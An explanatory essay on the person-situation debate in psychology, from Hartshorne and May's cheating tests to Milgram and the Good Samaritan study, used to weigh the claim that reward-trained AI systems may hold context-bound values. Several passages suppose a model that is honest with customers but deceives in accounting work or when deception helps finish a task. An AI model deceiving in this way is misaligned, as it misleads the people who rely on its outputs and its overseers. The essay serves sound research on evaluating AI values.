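# The person-situation debate in psychology as evidence about context-dependent values in people and trained AI systems

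## The person-situation debate and the argument drawn from it about AI

The person-situation debate in psychology is about how much of people's behaviour comes from their lasting characteristics and how much from the situation they are in. It grew out of a conflict between intuition and data. We describe people as honest, helpful or shy, and we rely on those descriptions when we choose a flatmate or lend someone money. But psychologists who followed the same people across situations found that their behaviour in one situation was a poor guide to their behaviour in the next. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, calls this conflict the "personality paradox".

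Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, have used this record to make a prediction about AI. They think people act differently in different contexts because reward and punishment shaped their values context by context, and that AI systems trained with rewards should turn out the same way. If they are right, an AI system might give honesty a lot of weight when it answers customers and almost none when it keeps a company's accounts, even though honesty has no greater downside in the accounts.

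### Terms

A *trait* is a lasting disposition to behave in a certain way, such as honestly, that differs from person to person. Krahe, in *Personality and Social Psychology*, distinguishes two uses of the word. Some psychologists use it only to summarize behavior, so calling Maria friendly means that she has done many friendly things. More of them use it to mean a hidden tendency that causes friendly acts when an occasion arises, so a person can be brave for years without ever meeting danger. The critics of traits mostly had the hidden tendency in mind, though Alston, in *Traits, Consistency and Conceptual Alternatives for Personality Theory*, complained that they hadn't made clear exactly what they were criticizing.

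A *value* is what an agent cares about and weighs when it chooses, as distinct from the resulting behaviour. A shop assistant may care about honesty as much as ever and still keep quiet about the manager's false receipts, because speaking up would mean losing the job. A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, such as keeping the job over reporting the receipts. Preferences depend on values, but also on beliefs and on what the agent would lose by each option, so an observer can learn a preference from a single choice and still be unsure of the value behind it.

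A *situation* is the set of circumstances in which someone acts, including the place, the company, the task and the likely consequences. *Context* means the same here and is the more common word in writing about AI. Mischel warns against sorting situations by surface labels such as "classroom" or "playground", since a child may be responding to something that happens in both, such as teasing. A *context-bound value* is a value whose weight in decisions changes with the context, even when the costs and consequences of acting on it do not. For example, someone has a context-bound value if they give honesty great weight with family and little at work, even though the same lie would bring the same gains and risks in both places. The silent shop assistant is not an example, because the threat to the job explains the silence.

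*Reinforcement* is a change in an agent that makes whatever preceded a reward more likely in similar circumstances. A child whose parents praise her for admitting she broke a vase becomes more likely to own up, at least to them and at home. When developers train an AI system this way, a program scores the system's outputs and adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. The argument that follows depends on how widely the change spreads to other circumstances.

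A *correlation*, written *r*, is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. To compute it for honesty in two situations, we express each person's score in each situation as a distance above or below the group's average there, in units of standard deviation (a measure of how widely the group's scores spread). We then multiply each person's two distances and average the products over the group. A result near zero means that one score doesn't help predict the other, at least along a straight line. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by the personality psychologist David Funder, says that at *r* = 0.40, a yes-or-no forecast of behaviour from a trait score would be right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The formula for this conversion is 0.5 + *r*/2.

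### How the quarrel went

In 1928 Hartshorne and May published a study in which they gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, steal and lie, apparently without risk of being caught. The correlations between the different tests were no higher than 0.31, and they concluded that whether a child deceives depends mainly on the situation. Gordon Allport, one of the founders of personality psychology, objected in 1937 that the two researchers had decided for the children which acts belonged together. Krahe gives the example of a child who might lie to escape punishment but have no reason to steal, having plenty of pocket money. That child's behavior follows a pattern, though not the one the researchers had defined. Allport also noted that a correlation over a whole sample does not show how consistent any one child is.

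Most researchers went on as before and kept finding low correlations. Mischel (1968) reviewed these findings in *Personality and Assessment* and concluded, in Krahe's summary, that there was very little support for consistency in personality outside some areas of intellectual functioning. He also coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers repeatedly found between a trait score from a questionnaire and behaviour measured in some other way. Hartshorne and May had instead correlated one behaviour with another, though later writers often quote a single ceiling, 0.30 or 0.40, for both comparisons. Krahe describes the effect on personality psychology as a profound crisis of confidence.

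Two camps argued over the results through the 1970s and into the 1980s. Fleeson compares their positions in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*. Trait psychologists held that a person's behaviour comes largely from their traits and is therefore similar much of the time, apart from reasonable adjustments, and that psychology should map how people differ. Their opponents, who held a view called *situationism*, thought that the immediate situation is the main cause of behaviour, that the same person acts very differently on different occasions, and that psychology should study how people react to situations. Situationists ranged from radical behaviourists, who explained behaviour wholly by rewards and punishments in the environment, to social learning theorists, who also gave a role to a person's thoughts and expectations.

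The situationists' account of where behaviour comes from is the part of the debate most relevant to AI. According to Krahe, they gave reinforcement the leading role in building and changing patterns of behaviour. On this account, a person who learns from rewards will be honest only in settings where honesty is rewarded. The situationists expected a person's behaviour to stay the same over the years only as far as the situations and their rewards did. They did not consider this flexibility a defect, and thought that someone who behaves the same way everywhere has failed to notice that circumstances differ.

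Seymour Epstein defended traits by arguing for *aggregation*, which means averaging a person's behaviour over many occasions before comparing people. A single act is a noisy sign of a trait, just as one exam question is of what a student knows. Other defenders denied that a correlation of 0.40 was small. Funder and Daniel Ozer recalculated the results of some classic experiments on the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, and found effects equivalent to correlations of about 0.40 or less. By this measure, the effects of these situations were no stronger than those of traits.

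The two sides disagreed partly because they used different methods. Trait psychologists relied heavily on people's ratings of themselves or of others they knew, while situationists relied on experiments and objective tests of behaviour. Experimenters assign people to conditions at random so that personal differences cancel out, and they count an experiment as a success when behaviour changes between conditions. Krahe, following a 1973 critique by Kenneth Bowers, regards this as a built-in bias towards situationism. Ratings can err in the other direction, because people may be consistent in what they believe about themselves without being consistent in what they do.

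*Interactionism*, a position between the camps, is the view that behaviour depends on how a particular person responds to particular features of a situation. Mischel's later work is interactionist and rests on what he and Yuichi Shoda call behavioural signatures, or if-then profiles, which are a person's stable patterns of acting one way in one kind of situation and differently in another.

Mischel said repeatedly that he never set out to abolish personality. In 2004 he wrote that most personality psychologists had read his 1968 book as an attack on their field that trivialised the person and exaggerated the importance of the situation. He also told of a student who was asked in a licensing examination which psychologist does not believe in personality, where the expected answer was "Mischel". By his account, the book's main message was that psychologists have to include the situation in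 their description of a person. He still held that broad traits are crude units that miss how finely people discriminate between circumstances, and he accepted the examiners' description of him if "personality" means a list of adjectives that ignore the situation. He disowned the claim that people have no lasting and distinctive character, but continued to assert that behaviour in one kind of situation only weakly predicts behaviour in another.

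Psychologists have more than once declared the debate over. Carson (1989), in *Personality*, regretted that it had not ended in a draw after Bowers's 1973 critique, as it could have. Carson thought that a 1988 summary by Douglas Kenrick and Funder read "like an epitaph", and that its lessons supported the reality of traits, which most personality psychologists had already accepted in 1968. Fleeson declared the debate over again in 2004, arguing that situationists were right about what a person does at a given moment and trait psychologists were right about how a person acts on average over weeks. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, held that the serious scientific argument had ended decades earlier and had shown traits to be real and important, though he concedes in his textbook chapter that the quarrel "continues to simmer". These writers agree that the debate is over,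 or nearly over, but disagree about who won. They disagree much less about the findings that single acts vary a great deal with the situation and that averages over many acts are stable.

### Three questions about consistency

The debate lasted so long partly because "consistent" can mean several things, and Krahe notes that participants often failed to say which they meant. *Cross-situational consistency*, usually reported as a correlation, is the extent to which people keep their rank relative to one another from one kind of situation to another. *Temporal stability* is the extent to which each person behaves the same way when the same kind of situation recurs. "Consistent" can also mean that the average person behaves the same way when the situation changes.

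The answers can differ completely. In an invented example, four people each get ten chances to cheat in an exam and ten at cards. The table shows how many times each person declined, with two possible sets of counts for the card game.

| | Exam | Cards, version A | Cards, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Cara | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Dev | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 3 | 6 |
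| Correlation with exam | | 1 | 0 |

In version A, all four cheat more at cards, and average honesty halves. Their order doesn't change, so the correlation is perfect. Computing a correlation starts by subtracting the group's average in each situation, so a shift that is the same for everyone doesn't affect it. In version B, the average stays the same, but the order changes so much that the exam is useless for predicting the card game. If the four sit another exam and play another evening of cards next month, and version B's results repeat exactly, then each person is perfectly stable over time even though the group has no cross-situational consistency.

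An experiment in which most people stop helping once they are in a hurry shows that average helping fell, but not whether the most helpful people in the calm condition would also have been the most helpful in the hurried one. A low correlation between two tests of honesty shows that children's ranks changed from one test to the other, but every child could still be repeating the same pattern week after week. Krahe notes that the correlation may also be low when two people in a group of four change their behaviour dramatically and the other two hardly change. A reader may then conclude that people in general are inconsistent, although half of this group was consistent.

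Even when writers use the same numbers, they describe the stability of people's rank order differently. In a chapter for students, Funder writes that the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue at a government office. Fleeson writes that the most talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar. The two claims involve different situations, but they also apply different standards of consistency. A correlation of 0.4 makes it more likely than not that someone in the talkative half of the party will be in the talkative half elsewhere, but it falls well short of guaranteeing that the most talkative person will rank first again.

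The choice of question matters even more for AI. To ask about rank, we need many models to compare. A company that has tested one model in a laboratory wants to know whether that model will behave the same way once deployed, and learning that every other model changed by the same amount would do little to reassure it.

### The argument about AI

Situationists had already traced human behaviour to reinforcement, and the argument extends this explanation to AI systems. Shard theory, one developed form of the argument, holds that past reinforcement builds sets of learned influences on decisions, and that certain contexts activate them. The argument's steps are listed below, with the kind of evidence that would bear on each.

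1. *Human behaviour varies sharply with context.* The evidence consists of records of the same people in many situations, experiments that change one feature of a situation, and repeated observation of individuals, and these answer different questions among the three above.
2. *So human values vary with context.* Behaviour can change merely because its costs did, so we need measurements of what people care about, or choices in which the context changes and the costs and consequences stay fixed.
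3. *Reinforcement made human values that way.* Here we would want to see that people's values differ between contexts along the lines of what earned them rewards in each, and that inheritance, imitation or reasoning explains the pattern less well.
4. *Reinforcement also shapes AI systems.* This calls for facts about how developers train such systems, and about how much of the resulting behaviour comes from rewards and how much from the text that a language model learned to predict beforehand.
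5. *So the values of AI systems will be context-bound.* Researchers can check this directly, by putting one model in different contexts with the stakes held constant, by training models on rewards in some contexts and testing them in others, by measuring what goes on inside the network, and by studying records of systems in use.

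## Records of the same people in many situations

Following the same people through many situations is slow and expensive, and psychologists have done it on a large scale only a few times. Hartshorne and May's study of schoolchildren was one of the first attempts and is still one of the largest.

### Ten thousand schoolchildren

Hartshorne and May began work at Teachers College, Columbia University, in 1924. John D. Rockefeller funded them to find out how moral and religious education affects children. American schools were then drawing up codes of virtues and teaching from them. In a dissertation that traces the study's influence on that movement, Fairchild (2006) quotes the study's procedures at length. For the tests of deceit, Hartshorne and May recruited 10,865 pupils in 23 groups, which ranged from expensive private schools to an orphanage. Each pupil spent about four hours on the tests.

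Most of the tests gave children a chance to cheat at schoolwork. In one, pupils handed in a vocabulary test and the researchers secretly copied every paper. At a later lesson, the pupils got their papers back with an answer key and marked their own work while the adult in charge paid no attention. The researchers compared each paper with its copy to see who had improved their answers. In another, children tried to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut. For one wooden puzzle, the chance of succeeding three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096.

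Other tests let children exaggerate their results in athletic contests, cheat at party games or get forbidden help at home. To measure lying, Hartshorne and May asked children whether they had cheated, and asked questions about good and bad conduct that a child might answer falsely to win approval. To measure stealing, they gave each child a box of puzzles containing a dime that seemed to belong to a puzzle the class wasn't going to use. The children returned their boxes to a large container, not knowing that the boxes were numbered by seat. Hartshorne and May gave up on a test of copying from neighbours because, even with the seating plan, they couldn't be sure who had copied.

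Later writers usually give 0.23 as the average correlation between the different kinds of test. By the conversion 0.5 + *r*/2, knowing whether a child was in the more honest half on one test lets us guess the child's half on another correctly about 62 per cent of the time.

Hartshorne and May called their conclusion the "doctrine of specificity". They held that a child's conduct depends on the nature of the situation, on what the child has already learned in similar situations, and on how far the child understands what the act implies. May had written in a 1928 conference paper, "Habits are specific, and they transfer only to situations that have elements in common." Some alignment researchers now make a similar claim about reinforcement. But the correlations cannot establish May's claim, because they don't show what each child had been rewarded for at school, at parties or at home.

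Some of the study's other results suggest that something carries over from one setting to another. Fairchild says that Hartshorne and May reported that deception ran in families about as strongly as eye colour, and that they inferred that children inherit something like a low resistance to temptation. They also reported a high correlation between honesty and intelligence. If intelligence correlated at 0.4 with honesty on every test (an invented figure), that alone would produce a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 between any two tests. But we still wouldn't know why brighter children cheat less. They may care more about honesty, or they may know more of the words on the vocabulary test and have less need for the answer key.

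The tests also do not separate how much a child cared about honesty from how much the child stood to gain by cheating, which may differ between a race and a spelling test. Hartshorne and May did not claim to have settled such questions. "The problem of motivation is not irrelevant," they wrote, "but it is another problem." Their tests therefore show that honest behaviour varied between settings, but not whether the children's values did.

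A correlation can also be low because one temptation is stronger than another. Suppose 10 out of 100 children steal the dime, 50 alter their test papers, and all 10 who steal also cheat. These children fit perfectly on a single scale, from those who do both, to those who only cheat, to those who do neither. Yet the correlation between stealing and cheating is only 0.33 if each is scored as yes or no. Tests that record how much a child cheated, as many of Hartshorne and May's did, suffer less from this problem. Still, the correlations might have been well below 1 even if the children were consistent.

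Roger Burton reanalysed the data in 1963. He kept the more reliable tests and looked for a common component, a weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between children. The one he found accounted for somewhat more than a third. He concluded that children do differ in a general tendency to resist temptation, but that this tendency does not divide them into the honest and the dishonest. An average correlation of 0.23 implies a component of roughly this size. If six tests all correlate with one another at 0.23, their largest common component accounts for (1 + 5 × 0.23)/6, or 36 per cent, of the variation. With no correlation, it would account for 17 per cent. So Burton read much the same numbers as evidence of a weak general trait, whereas Hartshorne and May had seen too little generality to speak of a trait.

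### Summer campers and college students

The classroom tests were contrived, and children may behave differently outside them. Theodore Newcomb's 1929 study avoided this problem by following 51 boys at a summer camp through 21 situations to see whether the outgoing ones were outgoing in all of them. Newcomb recorded daily behavior such as how much each boy talked at meals and how much of the time he worked or played alone. The average correlation across situations was about 0.14, and the most common value was zero. According to Mischel, the results shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to leave personality research for social psychology.

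In 1982, Mischel and Philip Peake published a more careful study of friendliness and conscientiousness among students at a college in the American Midwest. They first asked undergraduates which behaviours and settings were relevant to each trait. This partly answers Allport's objection that Hartshorne and May had decided for the children which acts belonged together, though a list that suits students in general may not suit each of them. Mischel and Peake then observed conscientious behaviour repeatedly over a semester, in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library.

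Different kinds of conscientious behaviour correlated at only about 0.13, even after averaging over repeated occasions. The same kind of behaviour was much more stable over time, at about 0.65. A student might regularly arrive on time for lectures and regularly return library books late.

Noisy measurement pulls correlations towards zero, so noise alone might explain the low correlation between settings. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If we take 0.65 as the reliability of each, the corrected correlation is 0.13/0.65 = 0.20. So even with unlimited observations of every student in every setting, the correlation would have been about 0.2. This calculation is rough, since it treats two averages as if they described every pair of behaviours, but it suggests that better measurement within each situation would not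 have produced strong evidence for a broad trait.

Mischel and Peake also asked students how consistent they thought they were. The students' answers correlated with how stable their behaviour was within one kind of situation, but not with how much it varied between kinds. Perhaps people believe in broad traits because they repeatedly see one another in the same few settings. For example, we see our colleagues behave much the same at work every week, but seldom see how they behave at home.

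### What averaging can do

Epstein defended traits by arguing that psychologists had compared single acts when they should have compared averages. The mathematics supports his argument up to a point.

Score each person in each situation in standard deviations above or below the group's average, and assume that the scores in any two situations correlate at *r*. Then add up each person's scores over *k* situations. The variance of this sum (the square of its standard deviation) is *k* from the situations taken singly plus *k*(*k* − 1)*r* from the pairs, which comes to *k*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Now take a second sum over *k* other situations. The covariance of the two sums (the average product of people's distances from the mean on each) is *k*²*r*, because every situation in one set pairs with every situation in the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the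 sums:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. It also holds for averages, because dividing every sum by *k* doesn't change the correlation. With Hartshorne and May's *r* of 0.23 and ten situations in each set, the correlation between the sets is 2.3/3.07, or about 0.75, so the children who are more honest across one set will mostly be the more honest ones across the other.

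But people often want to predict what someone will do in one new situation, such as a first week alone with the till. The correlation between an average of *k* situations and a single new one is *r*√(*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)), which grows much more slowly.

| Situations averaged | Correlation with the average of as many others | Correlation with one new situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
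| 5 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The ceiling in the last column is the square root of *r*. Even an employer who had watched an applicant in a thousand situations would predict behavior in the next one with a correlation of no more than 0.48. If we start from Newcomb's 0.14 instead, behavior in ten situations has a correlation of 0.62 with behavior in ten others and 0.29 with behavior in a single new one, and the ceiling is 0.37.

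The philosopher John Doris argues in *Character and Consistency* that when we call someone brave or honest, we expect them to act that way with a probability well above chance, in widely different situations, including ones that make it hard. A correlation of 0.75 between averages doesn't meet his standard, because we count on an honest friend to be honest on the particular occasion when it matters.

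The same arithmetic makes Mischel's personality coefficient look better. A correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 between a questionnaire and behaviour means that the questionnaire accounts for only 4 to 9 per cent (the correlation squared) of the differences in behaviour. But if single acts correlate with each other at 0.23, even a perfect measure of people's general honesty could correlate with any one act at only 0.48. If a questionnaire is related to a single act only through general honesty, a coefficient of 0.20 to 0.30 means that it correlates with general honesty at 0.20/0.48 to 0.30/0.48, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6. That is respectable, though the questionnaire still predicts single acts poorly.

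All these calculations assume that every pair of situations correlates equally, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that any two classroom tests correlate at 0.5, any two party games also correlate at 0.5, and a classroom test correlates with a party game at only 0.1. The average of ten classroom tests then correlates at 0.91 with the average of ten other classroom tests, at 0.18 with the average of ten party games, and at 0.13 with a single party game. A researcher who averaged only classroom tests would be confident of having measured honesty but would know very little about how the children behave at parties.

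Hartshorne and May's tests were weighted toward the classroom. By Fairchild's account, they included 22 opportunities to cheat in classroom work, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one at home, so an average over all of them mostly measures classroom cheating. Hartshorne and May acknowledged this limit and claimed to have measured deception only in the types of situation they had studied. Averaging helps predict behavior in a new situation only to the extent that it resembles the situations already in the average.

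Mischel accepts that averages show lasting differences between people and are useful for many purposes. He objects that averaging treats the effect of the situation as error, and so discards what he most wants to explain. An average is also the wrong summary for testing whether values depend on context, because it hides any such dependence.

### Cheating for money

Experimenters now mostly study dishonesty with short games for money. A participant tosses a coin or rolls a die in private, reports the result, and is paid for reporting one particular result. Researchers can't identify individual liars, because honest winners give the same answer, but they can work out how many people lied by comparing the number of claimed wins with the number expected by chance. If a proportion *d* are willing to lie and the chance of a real win is *p*, the proportion who claim a win is *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*.

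In *Who lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) applied a regression model based on this equation to 16 studies, with 5,002 responses from 4,855 people. In one study, an honest group would have reported a win half the time, but 74.2 per cent of participants claimed one. Solving for *d* gives (0.742 − 0.5)/0.5, so about 48 per cent were willing to lie.

The participants had also filled in a questionnaire on Honesty-Humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Heck and colleagues found that the odds of lying fell by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a person's score (odds ratio 0.53). If someone with an average score has a 30 per cent chance of lying, someone one standard deviation above has about an 18 per cent chance, and someone one standard deviation below about 45 per cent. If we assume that the yes-or-no report reflects an underlying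 willingness to lie that varies by degree, this corresponds to a correlation of about −0.33, slightly stronger than the range Mischel gave for the personality coefficient. Earlier analyses had often underestimated the link because they ignored the lucky winners.

The effect did not depend on age, sex or the odds of winning honestly. The only other trait that predicted lying was agreeableness, and it added no predictive power once Honesty-Humility was in the model. This is good evidence that people's self-descriptions are related to what they do when lying is safe and profitable. But nearly everyone in the data made a single decision, and the 147 people who made two did the same kind of task both times. So we can't tell from these results whether someone who lies about a die roll would also lie on a tax return.

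They do hint at how much the level of lying can change while the task stays nearly the same. In two of the 16 studies, participants had a one-in-four chance of an honest win and could gain five euros. In one, 26.3 per cent claimed the win, and in the other, 50.3 per cent did. By the equation above, about 2 per cent of the first group were willing to lie, compared with 34 per cent of the second. The participants and other details differed, so we can't say what caused the gap.

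*The Truth About Lies*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, covered a wider range of tasks, combining 565 experiments and 44,050 choices. It included coin flips, die rolls in which the payment depended on the number reported, and two tasks that involve no chance. In "matrix tasks", participants search grids for pairs of numbers that add up to ten and are paid according to how many they report solving. In "sender–receiver games", one player tells another which of two options pays better, and may profit from lying. Lying depended on features of the situation, such as the size of the reward, and of the person, such as age and gender. A similar share of people lied in die-roll and matrix tasks, but the liars in die-roll tasks exaggerated considerably more. The meta-analysis also found substantial evidence of publication bias, the tendency to publish some results and not others,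 for almost every measure of dishonesty.

In a meta-analysis, Gerlach and colleagues estimated that 52 per cent of people lie in die-roll tasks and 30 per cent in coin-flip tasks. Data Colada, a blog on which behavioural scientists check published research, disputed this comparison. The critics found that some of the estimates had little evidence behind them. In two groups of about 60 people, the meta-analysts had concluded that everyone lied, because nobody reported the worst possible outcome, but an honest group of that size would have included only about four people with that outcome. The dataset also counted a single paper 48 times, once for each of three conditions in 16 countries. People in that study were offered a Lindt chocolate for reporting a winning flip. If many of them did not want the chocolate, they had no reason to lie, and the coin-flip estimate would be too low. Counting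 the paper once raised the estimate from 30 to 35 per cent.

In their reply, Gerlach and colleagues accepted that they had made two coding errors and wrongly included one study. They recalculated the gap with stricter rules and got 50 per cent against 30. The result therefore still holds as a summary of past experiments, but it is much weaker as evidence that people treat dice and coins differently, because the incentives and participants also differed. Gerlach and colleagues agreed that only controlled studies could settle the causes.

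A more basic limitation for our purposes is that different people took part in the different experiments, so even a flawless comparison would show only average levels of lying, not whether the same people lie in each task. Gerlach and colleagues described direct comparisons of the four tasks as rare. They knew of three, all between die rolls and matrix tasks, and two of these had conflicting results about which task produces more dishonesty. They knew of no studies comparing the sender–receiver game with any of the other tasks.

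Giving the same people two of these games once each also wouldn't be enough to measure consistency. Suppose 30 per cent of a group always lie about coin tosses and the rest never do, so everyone is perfectly consistent. Each person reports one toss today and another tomorrow. Because half of the honest people win on any given toss, the correlation between the two days' reports is only 0.23, which happens to match Hartshorne and May's figure. Researchers would need many rounds from each person in each of several kinds of task. The older schoolroom tests came closer to measuring consistency because they could usually identify which child had cheated.

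### Ranks, levels and single models

The correlations in these studies compare people's rank within a group, so they cannot show how much the whole group changes. Time reported on tests that May gave to 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school. Under close supervision 3 per cent cheated, and more did once the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention. For a head teacher deciding whether to pay for supervision, the size of that increase matters more than any correlation.

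A correlation also depends on who is in the sample. Hartshorne and May tested children from very different backgrounds and reported that honesty varied with social and economic circumstances. When some groups of children are more honest than others on every test, pooling the groups makes the tests correlate more strongly than they do within any one group. A researcher who tested a single classroom might find a lower correlation between the same tests, even if the children were just as consistent.

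This matters if we want to apply the method to AI, because we can rank a model only against other models. We could give twenty models a customer-service task and an accounting task, count how often each one deceives, and correlate the two sets of counts. But the result would depend heavily on which models we chose. Suppose the twenty models differ only modestly and their counts on the two tasks don't correlate. If we add one model that is five standard deviations more deceptive than the average of the others on both tasks, the correlation rises from zero to about 0.54, even though the original twenty behave as before.

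To make a decision about a particular model, we need to know how often it deceives in each context. Doris points out that behaviour that almost anyone would show in a situation is weak evidence of an individual's traits, and that the informative situations are those in which people often fail. Similarly, if no model has a reason to answer a question falsely, an honest answer is poor evidence of how a model will behave when deception would help it complete a task.

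## Experiments that change one feature of the situation

An exam differs from a party in dozens of ways, so when children cheat at one and not at the other, we can't tell from a correlation which difference mattered. To find out, experimenters randomly assign people to versions of a situation that differ in only one feature, and compare how many in each group help, cheat or obey.

Situationists rely on a small number of these experiments. *Character and Situation* (2017) lists the ones Doris used in his 2002 book *Lack of Character*. They include Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, a study of seminary students based on the parable of the Good Samaritan, and several studies of mood and helping.

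### Orders to give electric shocks

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Milgram recruited members of the public for what he called a study of learning. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after each mistake, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the baseline condition, the teacher could hear the learner crying out in the next room, and 25 of 40 teachers still went on to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read the plan had predicted that about one in 800 would.

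That famous result comes from one of 23 conditions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them, with 740 participants, and checked the counts against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. Overall, 43.6 per cent of participants reached 450 volts, but the rate varied greatly between conditions.

| Condition | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline: learner heard from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
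| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Someone else gives the shocks while the teacher reads out the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
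| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

In the two conditions that Haslam and colleagues left out, obeying the experimenter meant stopping the shocks, and all 40 participants stopped.

In the pooled analysis, obedience depended most on whether the experimenter explicitly ordered participants to raise the voltage. Participants who could choose the voltage themselves almost never gave the maximum shock, so few of them could have wanted to hurt the learner. Features relating to the experimenter and features relating to the learner predicted obedience about equally well.

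The prestige of the setting made no measurable difference. Milgram repeated one condition in a dingy office in Bridgeport, where 47.5 per cent of participants reached 450 volts, compared with 65 per cent at Yale. Textbooks often cite this gap as a sign that people obey prestigious institutions. But when Milgram reran the condition at Yale and changed only the actors, the rate there fell to 50 per cent. With 40 people in each group, a drop from 65 to 47.5 per cent could easily be chance.

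Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, analysed when people refused to continue in eight of the experiments. In all eight, refusals were most common at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be let out. Experiments with less obedience had more refusals at that point, but not at any other. Refusals did not become more common as the learner expressed more pain. Many of those who stopped seem to have done so because the learner had withdrawn his consent, which is a good moral reason to stop.

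Later archival work has raised doubts about the experiments. Haslam and colleagues note that tape recordings show the experimenter often going beyond the four standard prompts, and that many participants seem to have been sceptical about the set-up. Participants who suspected that the shocks were fake could have continued without being willing to hurt anyone. In The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram’s shocking obedience experiments*, Haslam and Perry also stress the small samples and the changes of script and actors, and point out that fewer than half of the participants obeyed on average. But that average depends on which conditions Milgram ran, and would have been higher if he had run more in which someone other than the participant gave the shocks.

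Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's obedience experiment in 2009. For ethical reasons, he ended each session soon after 150 volts, so he measured how many people were willing to continue after the learner first asked to be released. Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* reports his conclusion that obedience was almost the same as nearly 50 years earlier. The details of Milgram's procedure are open to doubt, but it's hard to deny that many people who wouldn't continue unprompted will do so when instructed.

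There is much less agreement about why. Milgram's explanation, summarized in FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, was that people shift from an autonomous state into an "agentic" one, in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. Shard theory attributes the results to learned influences that the laboratory activated. The rates in the table are compatible with either account. They are also compatible with a third, in which people weigh the experimenter's wishes against the learner's in the same way throughout, and Milgram changes the considerations on each side.

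### A hurried walk past a stranger

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, based their design on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass by a wounded man and a Samaritan stops. Students at Princeton Theological Seminary filled in questionnaires about their religion and later came in, one at a time, to record a short talk. Some were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates and others about the parable. An assistant then sent each student to another building, telling some that they were late, some to go right over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. In an alley on the way, a shabbily dressed man sat slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

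Among the students with time to spare, 63 per cent (5 of 8) offered help, compared with 45 per cent (10 of 22) in the middle group and 10 per cent (1 of 10) among those who were late. Only 40 students took part, and if one more of the late students had stopped, the rate for that group would have doubled.

In this study, 53 per cent of the students preparing to speak on the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and people who retell the study often say that the topic made no difference, but the sample was too small to show that. Darley and Batson reported a correlation with helping of −0.37 for hurry and 0.25 for the parable. With 40 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from −0.61 to −0.07 for hurry and from −0.07 to 0.52 for the parable. So the parable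 may have had no effect, or an effect as large as that of hurry.

The questionnaires did not predict which students would stop. But among the 16 who helped, students with orthodox beliefs were more likely to insist on helping after the man had said he was all right, for instance by trying to take him for coffee (*r* = 0.63). Those who saw religion as a search for meaning were more inclined to take him at his word. Darley and Batson suggested that personality has more time to affect how someone helps than to affect the split-second decision to stop. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 16 people and relies on a category of helping that Darley and Batson added after a pilot study.

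Darley and Batson offered two explanations for why hurried students walked on, and neither assumes that the students cared less about the man. Some had not taken in what they saw. Almost all of them said afterwards that he might have needed help, but often they had not realized this as they passed him. Other students arrived looking anxious and seemed to have chosen not to stop. Darley and Batson wrote that "conflict, rather than callousness, can explain their failure to stop," because the experimenter was relying on them to hurry and helping the stranger meant letting the experimenter down.

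Other laboratory experiments, some of them by Darley and Bibb Latané, had shown that a person is less likely to help when other people could do it. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. This corrects the popular idea that crowds don't help victims, but it is compatible with the laboratory result. If each of four bystanders independently has a 44 per cent chance of helping, each will probably stand by, yet the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.56⁴, or about 90 per cent.

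### Found coins and pleasant smells

Unlike an order from a scientist or a promise to be on time, finding a coin gives a person no reason to act differently. In 1972, Alice Isen and Paula Levin published an experiment in which some people using a public telephone found a dime in the coin-return slot. Soon afterwards, a stranger dropped an armful of papers nearby. *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975) reports that 88 per cent of those who found a dime helped, compared with 4 per cent of those who did not. These percentages represent 14 of 16 people and 1 of 25.

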